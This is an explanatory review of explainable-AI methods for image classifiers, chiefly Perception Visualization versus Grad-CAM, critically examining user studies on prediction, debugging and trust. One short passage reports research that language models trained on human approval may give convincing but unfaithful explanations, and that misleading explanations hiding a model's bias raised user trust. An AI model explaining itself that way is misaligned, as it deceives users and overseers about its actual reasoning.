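# Do explanations that show what a deep model perceives help people trust and debug it?

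## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic and learn their settings from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. A deep network can label photographs very accurately, but nobody can tell why it chose a label by looking at the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that supply an explanation with the output, such as a heatmap over the photograph or a sentence in English.

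Not every system needs to provide explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that run without them, either because errors have no serious consequences or because people have enough experience with the systems to trust them. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, engineers cannot list every situation in which a car might fail, and a bank may want a fair loan model without being able to define fairness in code. An explanation then lets a person check for problems that the formal objective left out.

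The most common explanations of image models mark the regions of the picture that mattered to the output. Some researchers argue that this is too little, and that an explanation should show what the model has recognised there. They expect people to find a model's faults more easily with such an explanation, and to know better when to trust it. (In this literature a model "looks", "sees" and "perceives". The words are shorthand for what the numbers inside the network encode, and imply nothing about experience.)

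### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph, such as one of a cat sitting in a laundry basket, as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) aims to explain ResNet-50, a network that takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Its layers repeatedly combine neighbouring values. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The last of these layers produces a coarser 7 by 7 grid, with 2,048 numbers at each position.

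Those 100,352 numbers are the latent representation, which is what the network has computed from the photograph before it gives its output. One can think of them as a stack of 2,048 small feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each of the 49 positions. The final part of the network weighs the feature maps to give every class a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "cat" has the highest probability, the network's answer is "cat".

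No programmer chose the 2,048 patterns, and they carry no labels. One might correspond to fur, another to woven plastic, and many to mixtures that no English word describes. The network therefore holds information about what it has recognised in a form that people cannot read.

### What a Grad-CAM heatmap leaves out

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the regions of an image with the most influence on the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used ways of drawing one. For a chosen class *c*, such as "cat", the method first gives each feature map a weight:

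$$w_{k,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F_k(p)}$$

Here $F_k(p)$ is the value of feature map *k* at position *p*, $s_c$ is the score for the class before its conversion into a probability, and *N* is the number of positions. The derivative measures how much the class score would rise if that one value rose a little, and the formula averages this over all positions. A feature map that pushes the score for "cat" upwards gets a large positive weight. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds them all up:

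$$H_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_{k,c}\, F_k(p)\Big)$$

$H_c(p)$ is the heatmap's value at position *p*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that count towards the class remain. Software then enlarges the coarse heatmap to the size of the photograph and colours it.

The sum over *k* discards the information about content, because it reduces 2,048 numbers at each position to one. Suppose, in a much simplified network, that only two feature maps matter, one for fur and one for woven plastic, and that both have the value 1 in the centre of the picture and 0 elsewhere. The class "cat" gives fur a weight of 2 and woven plastic a weight of 0, and the class "laundry basket" does the reverse. The two heatmaps are then identical, with 2 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, although the evidence behind them is entirely different. Giulivi and colleagues begin their case with an image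 for which Grad-CAM gives essentially the same map for both classes.

Grad-CAM separates a cat from a dog well when they stand in different parts of a picture, but it has trouble when they overlap. Selvaraju and colleagues made explanation images from photographs that each contained two kinds of object. They showed 43 crowd workers only the explanation images and asked which kind of object each one depicted. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, compared with 44% with an older method.

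### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the case for showing what a model sees runs as follows.

1. Heatmaps show where a model looks and not what it sees.
2. Many of a model's faults lie in what it sees.
3. A display of what it sees lets a person predict its outputs.
4. A person who can predict the model can find and correct its faults.
5. That person will also trust the model when trust is warranted.

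Giulivi and colleagues measured whether people could predict the model. In their abstract, they then claim easier "debugging and deployment of deep models as trusted systems". Only the word "thus" connects predicting the model to correcting its faults and to trusting it.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ear. A heatmap can show that the ear mattered, but not whether the network responded to a pointed shape or a round one. At least for Grad-CAM, this limit follows from the formula. An experiment can test whether the limit matters to people by comparing cases in which the rival classes differ in location with cases in which they differ only in detail.

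Often, though, people can supply the missing content themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy at test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect a gender stereotype. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. This is a complete case of debugging with only a heatmap, but the researchers had invented the method, and no comparison group tried to debug the network without heatmaps.

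Researchers can find out how many of a model's faults lie in what it sees by auditing its errors, without using any explanations. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) did this for a large classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes and excluded 298 because the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. The panel judged 78.3% of the remaining 378 to be confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of white dog, and 13.8% to be spurious correlations, such as answering "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a screen but no computer. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that confusions between similar things account for up to 88% of errors on animals and other organisms, and a much smaller share on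 a harder set of images.

This supports the premise fairly well. When the network confuses two dog breeds, it has presumably found the dog, so a heatmap over the dog would add little. But the panel judged from the photograph and the labels, not from the latent representation, so where the fault lies is an inference. Given the same figures, a display of what the network sees would have to be sharp enough to distinguish one white dog from another to be a better alternative.

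The easiest premise to test is that a display lets people predict the model's output, an ability usually called simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term forward simulation for a test in which participants see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. One design problem is that an explanation can give the answer away. For example, a caption naming the predicted class would let participants score perfectly without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues therefore show explanations only while participants are learning how the model behaves, not during the test.

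Testing whether people who can predict a model's behaviour can also correct it takes more work. Researchers can train a model with a known fault and compare how often people with and without the explanation identify it. To test repair, participants must then change the model or its training data, and the researchers must measure the result on new inputs. Participants also need to know the right answer to recognise an error. A person may correctly predict that a network will call a neon sign a television, but she will only recognise the mistake if she knows that the object is a neon sign. Nearly everyone can identify the objects in household photographs, but most people can't interpret an X-ray, so predicting the model well may leave them no better at catching its mistakes.

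An experiment on trust has to include both correct and incorrect outputs, and participants must not know in advance which is which. If every output is correct, researchers can't distinguish participants who trust the model blindly from those who judge its outputs well.

### Five outcomes that studies run together

"The explanation helped" can mean several things, and it may refer to different people, such as a developer who wants to repair a model or a doctor who wants to treat a patient.

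| Outcome | What the person does | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Says what the output will be | Share of guesses that match the output |
| Noticing a fault | Spots a wrong output, or names what misleads the model | Share of errors or known faults caught |
| Repairing a fault | Changes the data or the model | Accuracy on new inputs, before and after |
| Deciding better | Answers the question itself, with the AI's help | Share of correct final answers |
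| Relying appropriately | Follows or overrules the advice, case by case | Behaviour when the advice is right and when it is wrong |

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Each of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment used a version with either two or eight features, with its formula either shown or hidden. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. However, they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate. When the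 model priced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see a formula corrected the error less than people who could not.

A second experiment showed the same pattern. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. This fits their suggestion that the extra detail had kept people from noticing the bathrooms. The result means that a good score on prediction cannot replace a test of error detection. It does not refute the argument for pictures of what a deep network detects, because a price formula is very different from such a picture.

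Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three kinds. In the strongest kind, application-grounded tests, people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and explanations by other humans serve as a baseline. Human-grounded tests use lay people and simplified tasks. Functionally-grounded tests use no people and score the explanation by a formula, for example by how few features it contains. The two cheaper kinds are useful to the extent that someone has shown their results carry over to the real task.

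### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice but to use it.

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Suppose an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. Ana follows it every time and also gets eight right. Ben overrules it only on the two questions it gets wrong, so he gets all ten right. Cora overrules it on two questions it gets right, so she gets six. Ben and Cora each agree with the AI 80% of the time, and all three people might give it the same trust rating on a questionnaire. Only Ben relies on it appropriately. Ana over-relies on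 it in the two cases where it is wrong. Cora does the same, and she also under-relies on it in the two cases where she overrules it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and warns against using agreement rates for this reason. Even Ana's record is ambiguous, because if she had reached the same ten answers before she saw the AI's, her agreement was a coincidence and not reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore had people answer first, see the advice, and then choose whether to change their answer.

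An explanation that makes Cora behave like Ana raises her score from six to eight. Semantic explanations, which show what a model has recognised, are supposed to do something harder, which is to make Ana behave like Ben. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain cannot have come from catching more errors, because people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

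*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compares two loan-scoring models that are each right half the time. One errs at random, while the other is reliable for some groups of applicants and unreliable for others, and an explanation shows which groups are which. A loan officer can reasonably trust the second model on the groups where it is reliable, even though it is no more accurate overall than the first. On this view, trust in a model's correctness depends on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper calls trust warranted when it comes from the model's actual trustworthiness.

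Some early evidence suggests that explanations can help people place more trust in the more accurate model. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers explanations from two networks that had both given the correct answer, and asked which network was more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with sharpened Grad-CAM images and by 1.00 with an older method. However, the workers only gave ratings and did not have to make any decisions.

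Trust ratings can be a misleading test of whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a certain level. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four, along with either a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised or four similar plates. The list is a very direct statement of what a system has recognised. When asked to predict the AI's answer, people scored 64% with either explanation. Other participants, who made the decision themselves, trusted the AI more with the list (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when its advice was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with the list, against 63% with the plates.

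### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

All of this assumes that the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to comment on a model's decisions. Its comments will sound right but need not reflect what the model computed. A network that learns to draw another network's latent representation carries a similar risk, because training on photographs may teach it to draw convincing objects whatever that representation contains.

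Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with their heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, higher than its predecessor's 0.208 but still low. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless, as a printout of all the network's numbers would be.

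For language models that explain themselves in words, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human approval may favour convincing explanations over faithful ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that shows the danger for users. People saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that hid it, and those who saw the misleading ones trusted the model almost ten times more.

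## Perception Visualization and its test on 98 participants

Giulivi and colleagues first presented Perception Visualization at a machine-vision conference in 2021. It shows what a network has recognised in a photograph by turning the network's latent representation of the photograph back into a picture. If the network has mistaken one object for another, the picture should resemble the second object.

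### Turning the latent representation back into a picture

Giulivi and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50 that they had adapted to PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with a few everyday classes such as boat, bus, chair and dog. They cut the network after its last convolutional layer, the last layer that combines neighbouring values. The part before the cut is the encoder, *E*, which turns a photograph *x* into its latent representation, a 7 by 7 grid of numbers. The cut only determines where the researchers read out these numbers, so it doesn't change the network's settings or predictions.

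They then trained a second network, the decoder *D*, to work in the opposite direction. It receives the grid and enlarges it step by step into a full-sized picture, $y = D(E(x))$. Networks that rebuild images often have shortcuts that carry fine detail from the early layers straight to the output. The researchers left these out because shortcuts could have given the decoder information from layers other than the one they wanted to explain.

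During training, the decoder's settings change so as to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how far the result is from what the researchers want. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{pixel}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{structure}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{latent}}$$

The pixel term adds up the squared differences between the colours of the rebuilt picture and those of the photograph. On its own, such a term tends to produce blurry averages. The structure term uses an index of similarity that takes brightness, contrast and local pattern into account, and that agrees better with people's judgements of image quality. For the latent term, the rebuilt picture goes through the encoder again, and the loss rises with the difference between the new grid of numbers and the original one:

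$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert E(y) - E(x) \rVert^2$$

This last idea comes from earlier work on image reconstruction by Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), as Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted it because the grid contains about two-thirds as many numbers as the photograph, so it might hold enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the photograph even when the network has misread it, which would hide the error. The latent term pushes the decoder to preserve whatever the encoder responds to, but it can't rule out copying, because a decoder that reproduced every photograph perfectly would also score perfectly on this term. An experiment is therefore needed to establish whether the pictures reveal errors.

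The last step is to mask the rebuilt picture with a saliency map. For every pixel and each of its three colours, the value in the finished picture is

$$p = (1 - m) + m\,y$$

where *y* is the value in the rebuilt picture and *m* is the strength of the Grad-CAM heatmap at that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour values also run from 0 to 1, and a pixel with 1 for all three colours is white. Where the heatmap is at full strength, the viewer sees the rebuilt picture unchanged. Where it is zero, the viewer sees white. In between, the colours are paler: a value of 0.2 under a heatmap strength of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

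Only *m* depends on the class being explained, while *y* is the same for every class. The two Grad-CAM maps for the cat in the laundry basket are essentially the same, so the two Perception Visualizations must be too. A viewer can still judge whether the rebuilt object looks more like a cat or a basket, but the method does not separate the evidence for the cat from the evidence for the basket. The researchers list a decoder that takes the class into account as future work.

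### A neon sign that became a television

The paper's main example of debugging is a photograph of a neon sign that the network labelled as a television. The Perception Visualization shows a rectangular object that resembles a television screen. In the visualizations of two other misclassified photographs, a black and white object in water looks like a boat, and an orange shape looks like a bus.

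Giulivi and colleagues infer from the neon sign example that the training set may have contained too few neon signs, in which case a developer could collect more. They argue that nobody could have realised this without the visualization, since "neon sign" is not one of the classes. That seems too strong. A developer reviewing the model's errors can already see from the photograph and the label "television" that the network confused a neon sign with a television. The rebuilt picture adds a clue about the cause, because it shows that the latent representation contains something like the outline of a screen. The proposed remedy is still a guess, because the researchers did not report adding neon signs to the training set and measuring the result.

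Another example makes a better case for the method. The network correctly answered "chair" for a photograph with a chair at the bottom, but the heatmap also covered a table. With only the label and heatmap, a developer could not tell which of at least two explanations was right. The network might have learned that tables usually stand near chairs, which would be a spurious correlation, or it might have mistaken the table for a chair. The rebuilt picture has a second chair where the table was, which favours the latter.

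Both examples depend on the error leaving a trace in the last convolutional layer. The researchers reason that when the network is wrong, its latent representation must be inconsistent with the photograph, so the rebuilt picture will resemble the mistaken object. But the error can also come from the final part of the network, which turns the representation into class scores. Suppose this part has learned to output "desktop computer" whenever the representation contains the patterns for a desk, a mouse and a screen. The representation of a desk without a computer would then be accurate, so the rebuilt picture would look like the photograph and the developer would see no sign of the fault.

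### How the survey worked

To test the method on people, Giulivi and colleagues followed the format of a 2020 user study of saliency maps by Alqaraawi and colleagues. They recruited graduate students through university mailing lists for subjects related to machine learning, and expected them to know something about AI. A web application assigned the students in turn to one of two online surveys, one using Perception Visualization and the other Grad-CAM. Each survey began with an introduction to its kind of explanation.

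Participants then saw 30 photographs, each with its explanation, and had to say what the model had predicted. The network had classified 16 of the photographs correctly and 14 incorrectly, but participants did not know which. PASCAL VOC photographs can contain several labelled objects, and the network can predict several classes at once. For the incorrect group, the researchers chose only photographs for which the network had predicted none of the objects present.

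Each question had five options. One was the model's top prediction, and another was "I just can't tell". The other three were objects in the photograph, with random classes added when there were too few. Both surveys used the same options, in random order. Someone guessing at random among the four classes would be right 25% of the time.

Ninety-eight people completed a survey, 40 with Perception Visualization and 58 with Grad-CAM. When the model was wrong, participants with Perception Visualization identified its output 35.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% for those with Grad-CAM. When it was right, the Grad-CAM group did better, at 95.9% compared with 75.5%. Both differences are far larger than chance variation among participants would produce.

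### Why 8.3% is below chance

A score of 8.3% is much worse than blind guessing because the photograph steered people to the wrong answer. For example, the network might call a dog in a photograph a sheep, with the options dog, sheep, bottle and train. The heatmap covers the dog. The participant sees a dog, has no reason to suspect an error, and answers "dog".

A person who did this every time would be wrong on all the model's errors and, if each photograph contained a single labelled object, right on all its correct predictions. The Grad-CAM group came close to this pattern, which Giulivi and colleagues had expected from people who got nothing useful from an explanation and so relied on the photograph.

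The Perception Visualization group did better on the misclassified photographs, but possibly only because the blurry, distorted pictures made people doubt what they could see in the photographs. Anyone who rejects the obvious answer will sometimes pick the model's wrong label by chance. The group failed to give the obvious answer on 24.5% of the correctly classified photographs. If they had rejected it equally often on the misclassified ones, and then guessed among the other three classes, they would have been right by chance about 8.2% of the time.

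| Approach | Model's 14 errors | Model's 16 correct predictions | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly among the four classes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always name the object in the photograph | 0% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Reject that object on 24.5% of photographs, then guess | 8.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Grad-CAM group | 8.3% | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| Perception Visualization group | 35.0% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

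The first three rows are calculations that assume one labelled object per photograph. If the options included several labelled objects, the luck figure would be somewhat higher because there would be fewer wrong classes to choose from. Even so, 35.0% is well above what general doubt would produce, so the rebuilt pictures must have given people some information about when the network was wrong or what it had answered instead. This is the paper's best evidence for the method. Still, participants failed to identify the wrong label in nearly two-thirds of cases, even though it was always one of the four options.

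### How often the model must be wrong

Over all 30 photographs, the Perception Visualization group identified the model's output in 56.6% of cases and the Grad-CAM group in 55.0%. This difference of 1.6 percentage points is smaller than the standard errors of the Perception Visualization scores, which are 3.0 points for the model's wrong predictions and 2.5 for its correct ones.

This near tie depends on how many of the photographs were errors. Suppose that a model is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and that people's accuracy on each kind of case stays as it was in the survey. Perception Visualization then comes out ahead if

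$$35.0\,e + 75.5\,(1-e) > 8.3\,e + 95.9\,(1-e)$$

It gains 26.7 points on each error and loses 20.4 points on each correct prediction, so the break-even point is

$$e = \frac{20.4}{26.7 + 20.4} \approx 0.433$$

The model therefore has to be wrong on more than about 43% of cases. In the survey it was wrong on 46.7%, just above that threshold. If a model were wrong on 10% of cases, the same figures would give 71.5% for Perception Visualization and 87.1% for Grad-CAM.

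In practice, people's accuracy would probably change with the error rate. Participants who see errors on nearly half the photographs may become suspicious, even if nobody tells them how often the model is wrong. Users of a more accurate model might trust the photograph more, which would help them on correct predictions and hurt them on errors. The break-even figure is therefore a rough guide. It also rests on only 14 misclassified photographs, and the published standard errors cover variation between participants but not the effect of choosing different photographs.

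Giulivi and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this calculation. They designed the method for a data scientist analysing errors, who picks out the images on which a model performs poorly. All the cases are then errors, so the relevant comparison is 35.0% against 8.3%. For other uses, they recommend showing Perception Visualization and Grad-CAM together, so that people benefit from the strengths of both.

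The researchers did not test showing people both Perception Visualization and Grad-CAM. At best, people with both displays would match the better group on each kind of photograph, which would give them 67.5% over the 30 photographs in the survey. But they would have to know which display to believe when the two suggest different answers, which amounts to knowing when the model is wrong. The Perception Visualization group also saw the original photographs, and still did much worse than the Grad-CAM group on the correct predictions. The researchers think this is because the rebuilt pictures were less clear. If they are right, adding a clear heatmap might not stop a blurry picture from misleading people.

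### Does the decoder add content of its own?

The decoder could mislead a viewer by copying the photograph, which would hide the encoder's errors, or by drawing convincing details that the latent representation does not contain.

The survey is good evidence that the decoder does not merely copy the photographs because, as Giulivi and colleagues point out, participants could not have identified the network's wrong answers from copies. It is weaker evidence that the decoder does not invent details. For example, the representation of the neon sign might lean slightly towards "television", and the decoder might have learned to draw a complete screen whenever this happens. Participants would then correctly guess that the network answered "television", but a developer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected a frame and a glass surface.

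To see how much depended on the decoder, the researchers trained another one on 8,000 random images from ImageNet. They had trained the original on 8,077 images from PASCAL VOC, the dataset they also used to train the network being explained. The two datasets have different sets of classes, so if the objects in the rebuilt pictures had come mainly from the first decoder's training images, one would expect them to change or disappear with the new decoder.

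The researchers compared the two decoders on four photographs and found that the main features remained. A shape resembling a train was still visible, although less clear. Features of a dog were still visible in two pictures, and possibly clearer in one of them. A television monitor was visible with both decoders. The researchers conclude that the pictures depend heavily on the latent representation and much less on how they trained the decoder.

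This makes it unlikely that the objects were an accident of one training set. But the researchers compared the decoders by eye on four examples, without a numerical measure or participants. ImageNet also contains plenty of dogs, trains and screens, so both decoders could have learned what these things usually look like. It would be more informative to train a decoder on photographs without televisions and see whether a screen still appears in place of the neon sign. If it did, the decoder could hardly have learned the shape from televisions in its training data.

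Making the pictures sharper could make this problem worse, because sharper pictures might contain more invented detail. The researchers tried adding a loss term from generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and so pushes the generator towards realistic results. It did not help, and they attribute this to the very large and sparse latent representation. They name visual clarity and faithfulness to the latent representation as separate goals for future work. The two may conflict, since a decoder that got very good at recovering the original photograph would stop showing where the network had gone wrong.

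Sharper pictures would still be necessary for the confusions between similar things that dominated the audit by Vasudevan and colleagues. The survey used broad classes, and a blurry shape may be enough to tell a boat from a bus. It doesn't show that a picture rebuilt from a 7 by 7 grid could help people with finer distinctions.

### From guessing the output to debugging and trust

The survey had no group that saw the photographs without any explanation. This probably matters little for the model's errors, because the Grad-CAM group behaved much as people with only a photograph would. It matters more for the correct predictions, where a group without explanations might well have scored close to 100%. If so, people were considerably worse at predicting the model with Perception Visualization than they would have been with no explanation.

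The unequal group sizes are another problem. The web application assigned people to the surveys in turn, so about the same number should have started each one, but 58 finished with Grad-CAM and only 40 with Perception Visualization. Giulivi and colleagues do not know how many people gave up, but they believe more did so with Perception Visualization, possibly because the pictures were poor. Those who finished that survey may have been more patient or better at reading the pictures.

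If 58 people started each survey and nobody abandoned the Grad-CAM one, then 18 people, or nearly a third, abandoned the Perception Visualization one. If all 18 would have failed to identify any of the model's errors, the average for Perception Visualization would fall from 35.0% to 24.1%, still nearly three times the Grad-CAM figure. So unless many more people dropped out, the dropouts cannot explain away the advantage on errors. The dropout rate does suggest that some of the intended users would find the pictures too unpleasant or too difficult to work with.

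The larger difficulty is getting from these scores to a conclusion about debugging. The survey measured how well people could guess the model's output, but the data scientist whom the researchers have in mind is looking at a list of the model's errors and already knows what it predicted. Perception Visualization therefore has its clear advantage on errors, where guessing the output is of no direct use to her. A picture that lets people work out the wrong answer plausibly contains something about how the network arrived at it, so the survey could be defended as an indirect test. But a caption naming the predicted class would pass the same test without helping her find the cause.

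A direct test of debugging would give developers the photographs, the correct labels and the model's wrong answers, show only half of them the rebuilt pictures, and ask them all to name the cause of each error and choose new training images. Giulivi and colleagues did not ask their participants for causes or remedies. Their survey comes closer to testing whether people notice errors, since anyone who answers "sheep" while looking at a dog has in effect realised that the model is wrong. But the researchers never asked whether a prediction was right, so they could not distinguish people who noticed an error but misjudged what it was from people who noticed nothing.

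There is even less evidence for the claim about "trusted systems". Participants did not rate their trust in the network or decide whether to follow its answers. The only relevant finding is that, in about a quarter of the cases where the network was right, people with Perception Visualization either believed it had given some other answer or could not tell. If they had used the pictures to decide which outputs to accept, they might have rejected many correct ones. The researchers hope that better reconstructions will make the method useful in medical imaging, where such false alarms could be harmful.

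### Later work by the same researchers

Two of the three researchers have since developed other ways of displaying what an image model recognises. *Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) returns to heatmaps instead of rebuilding the image, and produces a separate one for each of thousands of concepts. The method explains CLIP, a network that learns from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar latent representations. It cuts a photograph into overlapping patches and compares CLIP's representation of each patch with that of a dictionary definition, such as the one for "feline".

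They give the example of a classifier that uses CLIP to distinguish cats from dogs and labels a tiger as a cat. A conventional heatmap can only explain the classes "cat" and "dog". The new method can also produce a map for "feline", which highlights both cats and tigers, suggesting why the classifier confused them.

In the user study, 18 people explored heatmaps for photographs they could not see and tried to pick the right caption out of four. Fourteen chose correctly for at least three of their four photographs. Hiding the photographs improved on the earlier survey, because participants could no longer score points by naming what they saw. However, the correct answer was a caption a person had written for the photograph, not an output of the model. If CLIP had misread a photograph, a participant who understood its mistake would have lost the point. The study therefore measured how much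 of a photograph's content the heatmaps convey, and could not measure whether they reveal errors. It also had no comparison group.

In *Explaining Multi-modal Large Language Models by Analyzing their Vision Perception*, Giulivi and Boracchi (2024) studied language models that answer questions about images. They replaced the image encoder of one such model, LLaVA, with the encoder of an object detector, so that both systems used the same latent representation. The detector's labelled boxes then show what that representation contains. If the language model mentions a knife that isn't in the image, the detector may draw a box labelled "knife", showing where the mistake came from.

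Unlike Perception Visualization, this method changes the model it explains. GPT-4 rated captions for 100 photographs on a ten-point scale, giving the original LLaVA an average of 7.0 and the combined system 6.1.

To find out whether the boxes reveal invented objects, the researchers asked the language model about the contents of 1,000 photographs and recorded the detector's highest score for each object. Absent objects averaged 0.034 when the model wrongly said they were present, about twice the 0.017 average when it correctly said they were absent. But objects that were present and that the model overlooked averaged 0.113. A display limited to high-scoring boxes would therefore miss many of the invented objects, and a threshold low enough to catch them would probably fill the display with other boxes.

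The 17 participants in the accompanying user study, all students with a background in AI, saw photographs with two heatmaps instead of these boxes. They had to match each heatmap to one of two objects, such as a bicycle and a person. They were right 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both objects were in the photograph, so participants could solve the task by checking where each heatmap was brightest. Giulivi and Boracchi did not test whether the boxes help people notice when the model detects an object that isn't there.

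## Pictures of the features a network responds to

Perception Visualization belongs to an older line of work in which researchers turned the numbers inside a vision system back into pictures. Oliva and Torralba did this in 2001 for a compact summary of a scene, and others later did it for the features that object detectors used. Most detectors at the time computed features from the image using rules that researchers had written, then passed them to a classifier, the only part that learned from examples. The best-known features of this kind are histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, which record the strength of the edges in each direction within each small block of an image.

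### Turning hand-designed features back into images

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, begin with a HOG detector that mistook a patch of sea water for a car. Nothing in the photograph explains the mistake, but when the researchers turned the patch's HOG features back into a picture, it looked like a car. They had been developing this method since 2012 and named it HOGgles, for "HOG glasses".

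The method learns two dictionaries from millions of image patches. One, *U*, holds small image patterns, and the other, *V*, holds the HOG features that go with them. To invert a new set of features *φ*, the program looks for a short list of weights *α* that rebuilds *φ* from *V*, then applies the same weights to *U*:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\ \lVert V\alpha - \phi \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1, \qquad x = U\alpha^*$$

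The term with *λ* penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the picture *x* combines only a few patterns.

A dictionary can add content that the features don't contain. HOG does not explicitly encode colour, yet a version of the method trained on colour images often coloured grass and sky correctly, presumably because it had learned which textures tend to be green or blue. The Perception Visualization decoder might add content in the same way.

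The researchers took 2,000 objects from PASCAL VOC and asked online workers who had passed a qualification exam to sort the inverted pictures into 20 classes. Three workers judged each object. They chose the right class 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard HOG diagram, a grid of small black and white strokes, and 5% for guessing. Doctoral students in computer vision reached 23% with the diagram. Unlike the participants in the survey by Giulivi and colleagues, the workers did not see the photographs. They had to name the real object and not the detector's answer, so the study measured how recognisable the objects remained in the pictures.

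Workers were generally better at recognising the classes on which detectors performed better. Across the 20 classes, the rank correlation between worker and detector performance was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Workers recognised 68% of television monitors, for instance, but 9% of potted plants. HOG may keep what distinguishes a monitor but lose what distinguishes a plant, which would make plants harder for both people and detectors to recognise. But some objects may be harder to recognise in any form because they are small or partly hidden, which would also produce a correlation.

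A second experiment gives better evidence that the features caused the detector's errors. Workers did the detector's job, using inverted pictures to decide whether each patch contained a given object, such as a chair. The detector had scored all the patches highly, but only about a fifth of them contained the object. With 25 people's answers averaged for each patch, the workers matched the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they saw the original photographs of the chair patches instead, they were nearly perfect. The photographs therefore contained the necessary information, but it was lost somewhere between the photograph and the inverted picture.

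Vondrick and colleagues conclude that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove these false alarms, and that detectors needed better features. The inversion itself lost some detail, though, since a much slower algorithm, which ran for days, recovered finer detail from the same features. Their conclusion still fits later progress, because detectors improved a great deal once deep networks learned the features from data. The pictures were useful to developers as a diagnosis because they indicated which part of the system to replace.

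### Optimising an image to excite one unit

A deep network has no hand-written part to blame, so researchers began to ask what each of its learned features responds to. They usually study a unit, meaning one of the network's feature maps averaged over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with an image of random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation *a*. They then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

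$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here *η* is the step size. The result is meant to show what the unit responds to in general and does not explain any particular photograph.

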